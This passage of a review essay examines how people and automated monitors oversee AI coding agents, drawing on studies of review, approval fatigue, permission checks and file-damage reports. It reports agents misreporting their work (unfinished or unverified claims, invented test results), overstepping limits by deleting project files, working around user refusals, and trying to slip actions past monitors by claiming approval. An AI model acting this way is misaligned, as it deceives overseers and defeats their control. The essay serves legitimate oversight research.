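Projects accepted 28% of the badly mismatched pull requests and 80% of the others. Much of this gap comes from Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 mismatched descriptions and had only 8 of those requests accepted. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty changes and phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it". In some of the mismatched requests, Copilot may therefore have announced work it never finished, rather than falsely reported that the work was done.

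A description can also match the code and still make a false claim about its effect. Qi and colleagues tested this by running the software before and after the agents' changes. Of 30 accepted changes, 18 delivered the promised improvement, 3 fell short of it, and 9 made no significant difference or slowed the software down. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the software's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Of 23 rejected changes, only 6 showed the claimed improvement, in a rougher test with three runs each. The two groups aren't directly comparable because the researchers chose them in different ways.

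In one case, the agent Devin reported cutting the running time of a scheduling function from about 6 seconds to 70 milliseconds. The project accepted the change about an hour later. The agent had included a speed test, but nobody in the discussion reported repeating the measurement. Only 11% of the agents' changes contained such a test.

Agent-written changes may take more work to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people needed 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human-written code. It also cites Duma and colleagues, who found that many agent-written pull requests receive no review at all. For these, the accuracy of the description matters mainly to anyone who later investigates a problem. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) recommends training agents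 to describe the whole change and its rationale rather than combine the short notes they save along the way.

### Linking each claim to its evidence

Software could attach the relevant log entry to each claim in a report. A reviewer who doubted "All tests pass" could then open the test output. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich suggest marking any claim about an outcome when the log contains no action that could have verified it. A simple rule would be enough for common claims about tests, and would have caught the first example in their table.

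*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a more general system that turns a session into a map connecting claims to actions, files and checks. In one demonstration, an agent added a path-finding function to a software library. It ran its tests successfully, then noticed a case it had not handled, added a fix and ran a new test. The agent's final report mentioned one passing run, while the map showed the two runs separately, with the behaviour each one covered. A language model draws the connections and can get them wrong. *LEDGER* demonstrates the system on only two sessions, so its reliability is unknown.

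The agent can also learn to supply the links itself. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *TRACER*, trained a model that answers questions about images to cite the tool result behind each sentence. The reward was

reward = correct × traceable × (a + b × cited tool calls / all tool calls)

The first two terms are either 0 or 1, and a and b are fixed weights, so a correct answer with a single invented citation scores zero. The model scored 93.6% for traceability. Its accuracy was 78.2%, compared with 70.9% for a version trained to use the tools without citing them, and it made 30% fewer tool calls. Citing evidence apparently doesn't have to make an agent slower or less accurate. But this method required more than 10,000 training examples, and the answers averaged between two and three sentences, whereas a coding report has to summarise much more work.

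A report can accurately link a claim to a check that ran and passed, and the claim can still be false. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which OpenAI's Codex was given a task that included checking a live connection to an online service. The check passed and Codex reported success, but the software had reused a saved response and never contacted the service. When Codex had to review the underlying records before reporting, it found the saved response and stated that the live connection remained unverified. The study compared five such cases, each run once with the review and once without. The review revealed an undisclosed problem or an undecided choice every time, but five deliberately chosen cases can't establish how often it would help.

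Their larger experiments tested whether language models could act as monitors and flag decisions that a user should check. Some monitors received the original material, and others received a version that a program had grouped into related actions with links to the evidence. One test used real coding sessions, cut off just before the developer complained. Even with the grouped version, the best monitors cited a correct piece of evidence in only 61% of sessions.

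The researchers also mixed in sessions that contained nothing worth raising, which allowed them to measure false alarms.

| Monitor | Real problems flagged: original log | Real problems flagged: organised log | False alarms: original log | False alarms: organised log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 94% | 88% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 58% | 40% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 54% | 36% | 16% |

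GPT-5.6 Luna caught nearly all the decisions worth raising because it flagged nearly every session. GLM-5.3 benefited most from the organised logs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sessions contain a decision worth raising. With the original logs, GLM-5.3 would flag 370 sessions, 46 of them correctly. With the organised logs, it would flag 198, 54 of them correctly. The reviewer would have about half as many alerts to read and would catch slightly more problems, but nearly three quarters of the alerts would still be false, and GLM-5.3 would miss 46 of the 100 decisions.

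Better links alone won't close that gap. Sun and colleagues examined the failures of three monitors on the real sessions and found that, every time, the monitor had the necessary evidence but failed to identify which decision mattered.

The computing needed for such monitoring depends mostly on how much the monitor has to read. The sessions in this test averaged about 54,000 tokens, and the longest ran to more than 300,000. Human time is likely to be scarcer, and good links can save some of it. Zhang and colleagues' system picks out the web pages behind an agent's answer. With its help, 14 test users took an average of 130 seconds to reach a correct answer, compared with 168 seconds without it. But about one in five of the pages it selected were irrelevant, and it missed about one in seven of the relevant ones, so a reviewer who looked only at the selected pages would sometimes miss important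 evidence.

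## Experiments on people who check agents' work

Even when a claim is linked to its evidence, the reviewer still has to notice if the two don't match. Researchers test this by giving people agents' work that contains known errors. They can measure detection (the share of errors caught), the time reviewers take, and how confident reviewers are in their verdicts. A new kind of record can improve one of these measures and worsen another. Researchers also need to count false alarms to interpret detection, because a reviewer who rejects everything catches every error.

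### Errors missed in long records

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking the work of Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that uses a web browser. The agent displays its plan, a description of every action, summaries of groups of actions, and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

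In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once and could step in whenever they liked. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium instead of daily tickets. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the correct answer.

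People did better on simpler tasks. Only one of nine attempts to put a pizza in an online shopping cart went wrong. In that case, the agent wrote that it had added three items, and the participant believed it, although the cart contained two.

Participants found the record wordy and repetitive. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the details only if something seemed odd. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. The study didn't test a shorter record, so it can't separate the effect of wordiness from the difficulty of the tasks.

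### Three summaries of the same kind of work

The second study tested three ways of summarising a finished task, each shown with the full record available beside it. One was a flowchart of the agent's main steps. Another was a short text that explained the answer and linked to screenshots. The third listed the task's requirements, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It also listed the assumptions behind the answer, such as that the family would bring no guests to the aquarium.

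| Summary | Wrong answers caught | Correct answers accepted | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 390 seconds |
| Text with links | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

The rates of 39% and 65% represent 9 and 15 catches out of 23. Each summary was also tested on its own three tasks, so part of the gap may be due to one set of errors being easier to spot. People using the list of requirements took over two minutes longer per task than with the other summaries and went back to the full record more often. That extra reading may have helped them as much as the list did.

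Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." Reviewing the outline of a process catches missing steps much better than badly performed ones. A flowchart can show that the agent opened the right website and looked for a price, but not that it copied the wrong price. In the rate-limiting task, a chart of "read guidelines, write limiter, run tests" would look the same even if none of the tests covered the limiter.

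The mere presence of evidence could reassure people. Some accepted a wrong answer because they could see screenshots for every criterion, and several had not opened all the screenshots.

### Faster reviews and misplaced confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues linked the list of requirements and assumptions directly to the full record. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half of the answers were wrong. The counts in this table are calculated from the published averages.

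| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Correct answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence in correct answers they accepted (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 |
| Confidence in wrong answers they accepted (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

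The new display saved people some time, especially when they caught an error, but they caught no more errors with it. Accuracy rose slightly, only because they rejected two fewer correct answers.

The change in confidence was more worrying. With the original display, people were less sure about the wrong answers they accepted than about the correct ones, but with the new display they were about equally sure of both. A company that asked for a second opinion whenever a reviewer felt unsure would therefore no longer be able to rely on that doubt to flag wrong answers.

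The ticks beside the requirements may be partly to blame. They looked like completed checks, but the researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own record, so a requirement got a tick if the agent claimed to have met it, even when the claim was false. A company that requires its agents to fill in a checklist could create the same problem.

These samples are too small to measure detection precisely. With 24 wrong answers per display, the true difference in detection could be more than 25 percentage points in either direction. The rise in misplaced confidence is based on 11 wrongly accepted answers per display, and its 95% confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a very large one. The studies are more useful for identifying the mistakes people make, such as trusting a process because it looks sensible, than for estimating how often they make them.

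### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a much larger experiment on approval prompts, in which 1,053 paid professional testers used the company's coding agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it. Testers knew they were being evaluated but not that the study was about their approvals.

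Testers refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. Anthropic's automated check, a language model that reviews each action before it runs, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published figures also show the overlap between the commands testers refused and those the check blocked.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

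Adding the testers' verdicts to the automated check would have raised detection only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Testers caught about 15% of the commands the check blocked and 5% of those it missed. They apparently were not especially good at catching what the check missed, at least with commands of this kind.

Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check stayed equally reliable. This is the most direct measurement of approval fatigue in this area. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than tracking the same people as they tired. Anthropic didn't report whether it randomized the command's position. If the position wasn't random, some of the drop could come from differences between people who had short and long sessions.

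Fatigue also explains only a small part of the failure. Testers who saw the command early still approved it about 83% of the time, so if nobody had tired, overall detection would have been roughly 17% instead of 13.6%. Even at the start, testers were less reliable than the 20% that Turan assumed for an exhausted reviewer. Sending people fewer prompts would probably help a little, but they would also need a reason to read the prompts.

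The 13.6% result is not a reliable general figure for human oversight. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. A developer protecting a company's live database might be more careful. Anthropic also published no false-alarm rate for this experiment, so the comparison with the automated check covers only dangerous commands. Developers approve nearly all prompts in ordinary use too, but most of those commands are harmless.

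The experiment doesn't reveal whether a longer or better justification would have helped, because Anthropic didn't vary the amount of explanation.

### Longer explanations

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) varied explanation length in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*. In their second experiment, 179 people estimated how likely a language model's answers were to be right. Some answers came with only a statement such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" (median length nine words). Others came with a short explanation (24 to 34 words, depending on the model) or a long one (64 to 115 words).

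People became more confident in the answers as the explanations got longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers measured this second ability by how often a right answer received a higher confidence rating than a wrong one. Guessing would give 50%. The result was 57% with no explanation and 54% with a long one, and a statistical test gave moderate evidence of no real difference.

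In the same study, the models' internal probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones about 75% to 78% of the time, so the models had useful information about their reliability that was missing from their normal explanations. In the subset of cases where the wording matched the model's internal confidence, with "I am not sure" on doubtful answers and "I am sure" on likely ones, people's ratings were more accurate and better at separating right from wrong. A few words expressing doubt helped people more than a hundred words of explanation did, which makes reward models' tendency to penalise hedging more harmful.

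Matching the wording did not make people's own final answers more accurate. They could recognise that the model was probably wrong without knowing the right answer. That would still help someone reviewing an agent, because a reviewer can send doubtful work back without being able to fix it. But the experiment used older models and people with little knowledge of the subjects, so professional reviewers might react differently.

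Several later experiments also found that confidence or satisfaction rose more than accuracy. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions. Seeing its explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) rewrote the reasoning for mathematics problems as longer, self-contained steps. Readers found these steps more useful and easier to use, but did not judge the answers more accurately or become more likely to correct mistakes.

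*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations can also increase trust in both right and wrong answers. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) planted errors in chains of reasoning and found that readers who trusted a model more were less likely to notice them. Missing steps were particularly hard to spot. This matters for agents' reports because a report may not mention that a test was skipped, and the reviewer has to notice that it is missing.

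### Arguments for and against an answer

Some experiments have compared different kinds of explanation rather than different lengths. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 high-school graduates problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a small bonus for every correct judgment.

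| What accompanied the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The one-sided argument made people accept more answers, both right and wrong. The two-sided version reduced acceptance of wrong answers the most, and people also accepted more of the right ones. In Palod and colleagues' results, the summary of the trace also improved both slightly, although they conclude that only the two-sided version did. The full trace led people to accept more right answers without accepting more wrong ones. With 25 people per group, most of these differences could be due to chance.

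Asking an agent for the two-sided version is still promising and takes little effort. A developer could ask for the reasons to believe that the rate limiter follows the guidelines and the strongest reason to doubt it. However, participants rated the one-sided argument as the most helpful, so a company that chose its report format by surveying reviewers might pick the one that misled participants most.

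### Making errors easier to check

According to earlier research summarised in *Trusting the Tool* (2026), explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation can make checking easier by linking to the sentence or number that settles the question, but not by merely making the answer more believable.

In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers about documents using the whole document, a few passages retrieved by a search program, or an explanation written by a language model. The passages and the explanations both saved time, and people's confidence stayed high. But the explanations made people worse at detecting wrong answers, and the passages were a better compromise for simple questions. For complicated questions, reading the whole document may still have been more accurate.

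*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to approval prompts. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice data into a file called report.csv and, a few steps later, asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and file name look fine, so the reviewer can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

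Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, using one of four prompts.

| What the prompt contained | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's original limits and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
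| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

In the last version, a sentence above the buttons stated that the attachment contained raw invoice data and that the agent was about to send it to the auditor. Software produced this sentence from recorded events without using the agent's own account. Reviewers could click through to those events.

More information improved detection here, and people's confidence also became a better guide to whether they were right. The results probably differed from those of the earlier experiments because the extra text contained facts that could settle the question, whereas longer explanations mostly contained argument. The benefit of organising the facts is less certain than the benefit of providing them. After statistical adjustment, the organised version reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with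 the log, but the plausible range ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The organised version did not help when a violation depended on several linked steps.

The extra detail made reviewing slower and more demanding. If an agent asked for approval before each of the 65 tool calls in an average coding session, a reviewer would need about 18 minutes with the short descriptions and 42 with the logs. Detailed prompts are therefore practical for a few important decisions, but much less practical for every command.

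Hossain and colleagues' reviewers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the short description, far more than Anthropic's testers did. The studies differed in their tasks and participants, and also in how often problems appeared. Every other request that Hossain and colleagues' reviewers saw was unsafe, which gave them good reason to keep looking. Experiments with this many problems probably make reviewers seem more alert than they would be in ordinary work.

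A diagram can also help if it lets people inspect the work at each step. In *From Review to Reuse* (2026), 20 regular users of AI agents reviewed office tasks such as screening job applications. In some sessions, they could see the agent's steps as a graph, open each step to read its inputs and outputs, and rerun it. They judged the result correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the graph and 7 of 23 without it.

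The graph's benefit depended on the type of error, which may explain the apparent conflict with the poor results for flowcharts in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study. In one task, the agent had swapped the destinations of two groups of articles, and the swap was visible in the graph's branches. Five of six people caught this error with the graph, compared with one of six without it. In another task, the agent had accepted a fictional place as a European location, and the graph made little difference (three of six people caught the error with it, compared with two of six without it).

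People who compared sources, for example by checking the original request against the output, succeeded in 17 of 23 sessions. Those who looked only at the output succeeded in 1 of 10. Careful people may have been more likely to compare sources, so the habit might not help everyone as much. Every task contained an error, so the experiment could not count false alarms, and a person who suspected everything would have scored perfectly.

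### Software as the first reader

If people review approval prompts poorly, software could check an agent's actions first. Anthropic's check has a quick first pass that allows most actions and a second pass that uses reasoning to assess any the first one flags. If the second pass blocks an action, the agent has to find another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to prompting the user for approval.

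The check reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose or the results of its tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that an agent could otherwise get an action past the check, for instance by claiming that the user had already approved it. When the developers added both the prose and the tool results at once, the check became worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request. The drop can't be attributed to the prose alone, but it gives reason to doubt that an agent's justifications make an automated reviewer more accurate.

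In that earlier evaluation, the check blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees and missed 17% of 52 real actions that had gone too far. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. At those rates, the check would block about 8 of the dangerous actions and 40 harmless ones. A person who reviewed only the blocked actions would read about 48, of which about one in six would be dangerous.

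In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. A request to "clean up the PR", for example, doesn't authorise an agent to overwrite the project's history. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026), an outside test of the checks in three coding agents, found that decisions improve when the limits of the user's permission are explicit. A sentence from the user about what the agent may delete could therefore help the check more than several paragraphs of justification from the agent.

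The check's performance also depends on how it is tested. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, attacked the August version of Anthropic's check with synthetic examples. After Anthropic strengthened the check, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were more malicious than the mistakes agents normally make, so the 7% figure doesn't replace the 17%.

Hossain and colleagues' monitoring software, which tracks where data came from, detected 95% of violations visible in a single action and 86% of those that depended on earlier steps. When the software could block actions, one agent carried out unsafe actions in 6 of 120 runs, down from 52, and completed 100 of 120 legitimate tasks, down from 104. A complete action log is valuable for this kind of software even if no person reads it. When the researchers removed part of the record, the share of legitimate tasks completed fell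 to 76.7%, because the software blocked anything it couldn't assess.

### When the software asks a person

Catching a problem doesn't help if the reviewer approves the action anyway. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested this with 113 people who didn't work in software. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance, went beyond what the user had asked for.

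One group had to approve or refuse every action. For a second group, a language model allowed eight actions and referred ten to the participants, including all seven that went too far. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| How the group decided | Unrequested actions blocked | Average number of prompts | Average total time |
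|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 seconds |
| A model reviewed actions first | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 seconds |
| People set rules in advance | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 seconds |

The model caught every unrequested action, but people approved 46% of them when asked. Having a model read first reduced the number of prompts and saved a little time, but didn't improve the final result. People in the third group mostly set their rules to "ask me" and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions that reached them. All three groups felt similarly in control despite differences in what they had blocked.

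Some of these approvals may have been reasonable. More than 80% of people in every group allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, which the user hadn't requested but might well appreciate. The experiment measured whether people kept the assistant within its instructions, but some may have cared more about whether an action was useful.

### Trust in the second model

Reviewers who see only the cases a model flags depend on it to flag every problem. *Trusting the Tool* distinguishes two errors that follow from relying too much on automation. People can accept wrong advice, or they can miss a problem because the software didn't flag it. Reading flagged cases carefully protects only against the first error.

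In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos. They caught 51% of the planted errors in which the system reported something that wasn't there, and 40% of those in which it missed something that was. They also objected to 10% of the correct assessments. They often recognised a faulty assessment but didn't change their own rating.

Adding another model helps less than it might seem. In *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026), the combined reviews of two different models matched only 56.7% of planted errors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) cites a panel of nine model judges whose mistakes overlapped so much that the panel amounted to about two independent votes. If judges each independently missed 20% of errors, nine would almost never all miss the same error, but two would both miss 4% of errors.

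People are useful where they make different mistakes from the software. The same review describes AI agents that checked 72 student research projects. The agents reliably caught problems in code and data but missed problems of interpretation. People miss problems too. In an older experiment that the review cites, 203 peer reviewers found about a third of the ten major errors in a paper. Still, asking a person whether the results support the conclusion seems a better use of their time than asking whether to run another routine command.

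Anthropic recommends that people keep reviewing high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but its experiment gives little reason to trust that review if it consists of clicking through ordinary prompts. Earlier research cited in *Trusting the Tool* suggests having people decide before they see the AI's recommendation. A company could combine this with the evidence-based prompts that Hossain and colleagues tested, and use both only for the few actions that would be hard to undo.

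The company would also need to know what its software misses. If the software lets through one dangerous action among an agent's 10,000, a random sample of 500 actions has only about a 5% chance of including it. Planting known dangerous commands that can't run, as Anthropic did, is far more efficient. A hundred of them would give a rough miss rate for the software, and showing some to the reviewers would give a rough miss rate for the reviewers.

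## Usage data and interviews with overseers

In an experiment, researchers know which actions are dangerous, so they can count how many a reviewer misses. Records of ordinary use cover far more decisions, made by people with real projects to protect, but nobody has marked which of those decisions were wrong. Interviews can explain some of the behaviour if people remember it accurately and describe it honestly.

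### Approvals in everyday use

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. They reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic thinks the high approval rate means many users click through by reflex, although it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The approval rate alone can't show whether people are paying attention. Suppose 1,000 prompts include 20 that a user ought to refuse. A careful user reads everything and refuses those 20, plus 10 harmless ones to be safe. A careless user refuses 30 at random and on average catches fewer than one of the 20. Both approve 97% of prompts. Doctors' override rates for drug alerts had the same weakness.

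The gap between rejection rates for plans and single actions is also hard to interpret. A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach. Once they accept a plan, most of the commands that follow from it should be acceptable too, so even a fully attentive user would refuse far fewer commands than plans. Still, the 39% figure shows that people push back when they have a real choice to make.

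Many users have also reduced the number of prompts they see. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. 5% allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all users or only of those with a rule, so either about 48% or about 24% of users had rules this broad. 62% of users had at some point switched prompts off or told the software not to ask again about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off.

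These settings make the 97% figure harder to interpret, because a command that a rule allows never produces a prompt. If users allowed only the safest commands this way, the commands that still produced prompts would be riskier than average, and a 97% approval rate would be more worrying. But broad rules also let dangerous commands run without a prompt.

### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also looked for actual harm by comparing sessions in which users approved actions themselves with sessions in auto mode, where its automated check reviews the actions. It included only sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged for review and whose users had agreed to share their data.

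A model graded each session from 0 to 10 for the severity of any harm, and separately for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Deleting rows from a live database would score 7 for severity. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm that scored at least 7 and that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The gap held at every severity threshold Anthropic tested.

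However, Anthropic did not assign users to the two modes at random. People who kept manual approval may have been working on riskier systems or had a different level of experience. Some sessions with manual approval may also have included commands that a broad rule allowed without anyone reviewing them.

The published rates cover only flagged sessions, so they could also differ even if the two modes were equally safe. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, and the safety software flagged 100 of the manual ones and 260 of the automatic ones. At the published rates, each group would contain about six seriously harmful sessions. Anthropic doesn't give the share of sessions flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out. It also doesn't compare the model's grades with human ones. The result is consistent with the experiment in which paid testers approved most dangerous commands, but it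 is much weaker evidence.

### What practitioners read and what they skip

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they decide what to let AI agents do. They interviewed 18 people between June and August 2026, then used the answers to write a survey, which 115 others completed. Of these, 107 answered the questions about permissions and oversight. Respondents could choose more than one answer.

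| What respondents reported | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| Reading permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skimming them | 33.6% |
| Approving by default | 20.6% |
| Becoming less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Checking requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| Sometimes cutting short or skipping the agent's reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information | 42.1% |
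| Wanting lasting records or audit logs | 57.9% |

Overseers can skip an agent's reasoning and still want more logs, since a log can go unread until somebody needs it. One interviewee wanted every command logged to leave an audit trail. Another thought that following an agent's reasoning too closely would turn a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". A third, given three hours to deliver some work, would test the result and ship it without reading anything.

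Salerno and colleagues warn companies against building software that learns what to allow from a user's past approvals. A user who clicked "allow" 50 times may have been tired or in a hurry, and may not want the software to approve similar requests automatically. Refusals can be ambiguous too. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different method. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new method respected the earlier refusals. A prompt that let users choose between "not this command" and "don't do this by any means" would make their intention clearer.

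People who answer a survey about permissions probably care more about them than most users do. They may also overstate how careful they are. Of those surveyed, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read the requests carefully. Salerno and colleagues cite an eye-tracking study that found a similar gap between how developers said they reviewed code and how they actually did it.

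### Shortcuts for checking finished work

In Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu's *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), 17 experienced developers described how they oversee agents, in interviews of about an hour each in July and August 2025. The researchers worked at Microsoft. Twelve of the developers did too, because people at other companies were reluctant to discuss confidential work.

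These developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They set limits, agreed a plan and divided the work into small pieces. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, probably because small tasks finished quickly and they could check the result afterwards. For that final check, they relied on four shortcuts:

- treating the plan as an accurate description of what the agent did
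- treating code that passed its tests as correct
- glancing over the changes, the agent's reasons or its summary for anything odd
- trusting the agent when they didn't know the subject themselves

Some of these shortcuts are safer than others. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that coding agents often drop planned steps, so reading the plan is a poor substitute for reading the log. Passing tests are better evidence if the developer knows what the tests cover and sees the test program's own output. Trusting the agent on unfamiliar work is the hardest to defend, because that is where the developer is least able to notice a mistake. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that the lines "looked legit".

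The developers also checked agents' work more closely when the stakes were higher. One read and approved every line of code that would join a larger system, since colleagues would later ask how it worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration. When an agent fixed a mistake, some developers reviewed all of the code again because the agent might have changed something else, so a small correction could take nearly as long to check as the original work.

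An earlier observational study, *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), found that developers did tend to follow an agent's work live. Afterwards, they preferred reading diffs, which list the changed lines, to reading the agent's explanations. The difference in live monitoring may come from the tasks or from the presence of a researcher. The preference for diffs makes sense either way, because a diff shows the work itself rather than the agent's account of it.

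Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, watched four software engineers use the agent Cline to write a program that copied data between spreadsheets. All four concentrated hard at the start, and most read the plan closely. Once the agent began producing code and running tools, two looked away from the screen. The title comes from a remark by the most experienced of the four.

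Afterwards, none of the engineers could say how many functions the program contained, and only two could explain what the first one did. The first question is a poor test of oversight, because a careful reviewer has little reason to count functions. Being unable to explain the first function is more troubling, though a small spreadsheet task with nothing at stake may not have justified a close reading. The engineer who refused to read everything also noticed that the output was inconsistent, and gave the agent clearer instructions until it was right. With four people and one task, the study can illustrate how attention drifts but can't establish how often this lets errors through.

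### Reports of damaged and leaked files

People who skip a record usually come to no harm, so interviews about ordinary work describe few disasters. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Most came from GitHub, and the rest from social media, product forums, blogs and a database of security flaws. The reports covered 158 cases of confirmed harm, 49 demonstrated attacks and 83 weaknesses that had not yet caused damage. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all 290, and reviewed its labels.

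User review was a factor in 105 reports. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't contain enough information for a sound decision (a few reports involved both). For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but the prompt doesn't show what the code will do, so rereading it wouldn't help. Strict settings can also backfire. One user turned off deletion protection so that an agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

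Where the agent's reaction was known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, recognised the damage and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account, such as invented test results, in 11%. Someone who relied on the agent's self-report would therefore often have learned nothing about the damage. These percentages come from cases that somebody noticed and thought worth publishing, so they can't be used to estimate how often agents damage files or how often inattention is to blame.

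Zhong and colleagues propose replacing many approval prompts with a single review at the end. Their software holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them, and asks beforehand only about sensitive files, because reading a password can't be undone. It also shows the agent what each command changed. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive effects. In the other three, the changes remained on hold for the user to reject, but a user who accepted everything without looking would have let them through.

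### Time spent managing agents

Running several agents at once creates extra work. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own company in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* and called this work "meta-work". Meta-work rose from 10% to 22% of staff's agent sessions in six months. It includes monitoring pipelines in which agents carry out a series of steps, and building tools that show what agents are doing, so it covers a good deal of engineering as well as checking. The figures are shares of sessions, not working hours, so they don't show how much time employees spent reading agents' records.

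According to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), the researchers drew on usage logs, personnel records, calendars and interviews with 17 employees. By August, agents that employees directed interactively worked six hours for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their week to read everything their agents wrote. One engineer quoted in *At Anthropic, AI agents wait on people 80% of the time* (Fortin, 2026) compared the agents to a small child who sounds equally alarmed about a juice box and a cut finger. If every request looks equally urgent, the reviewer has to read each one to find out whether it matters.

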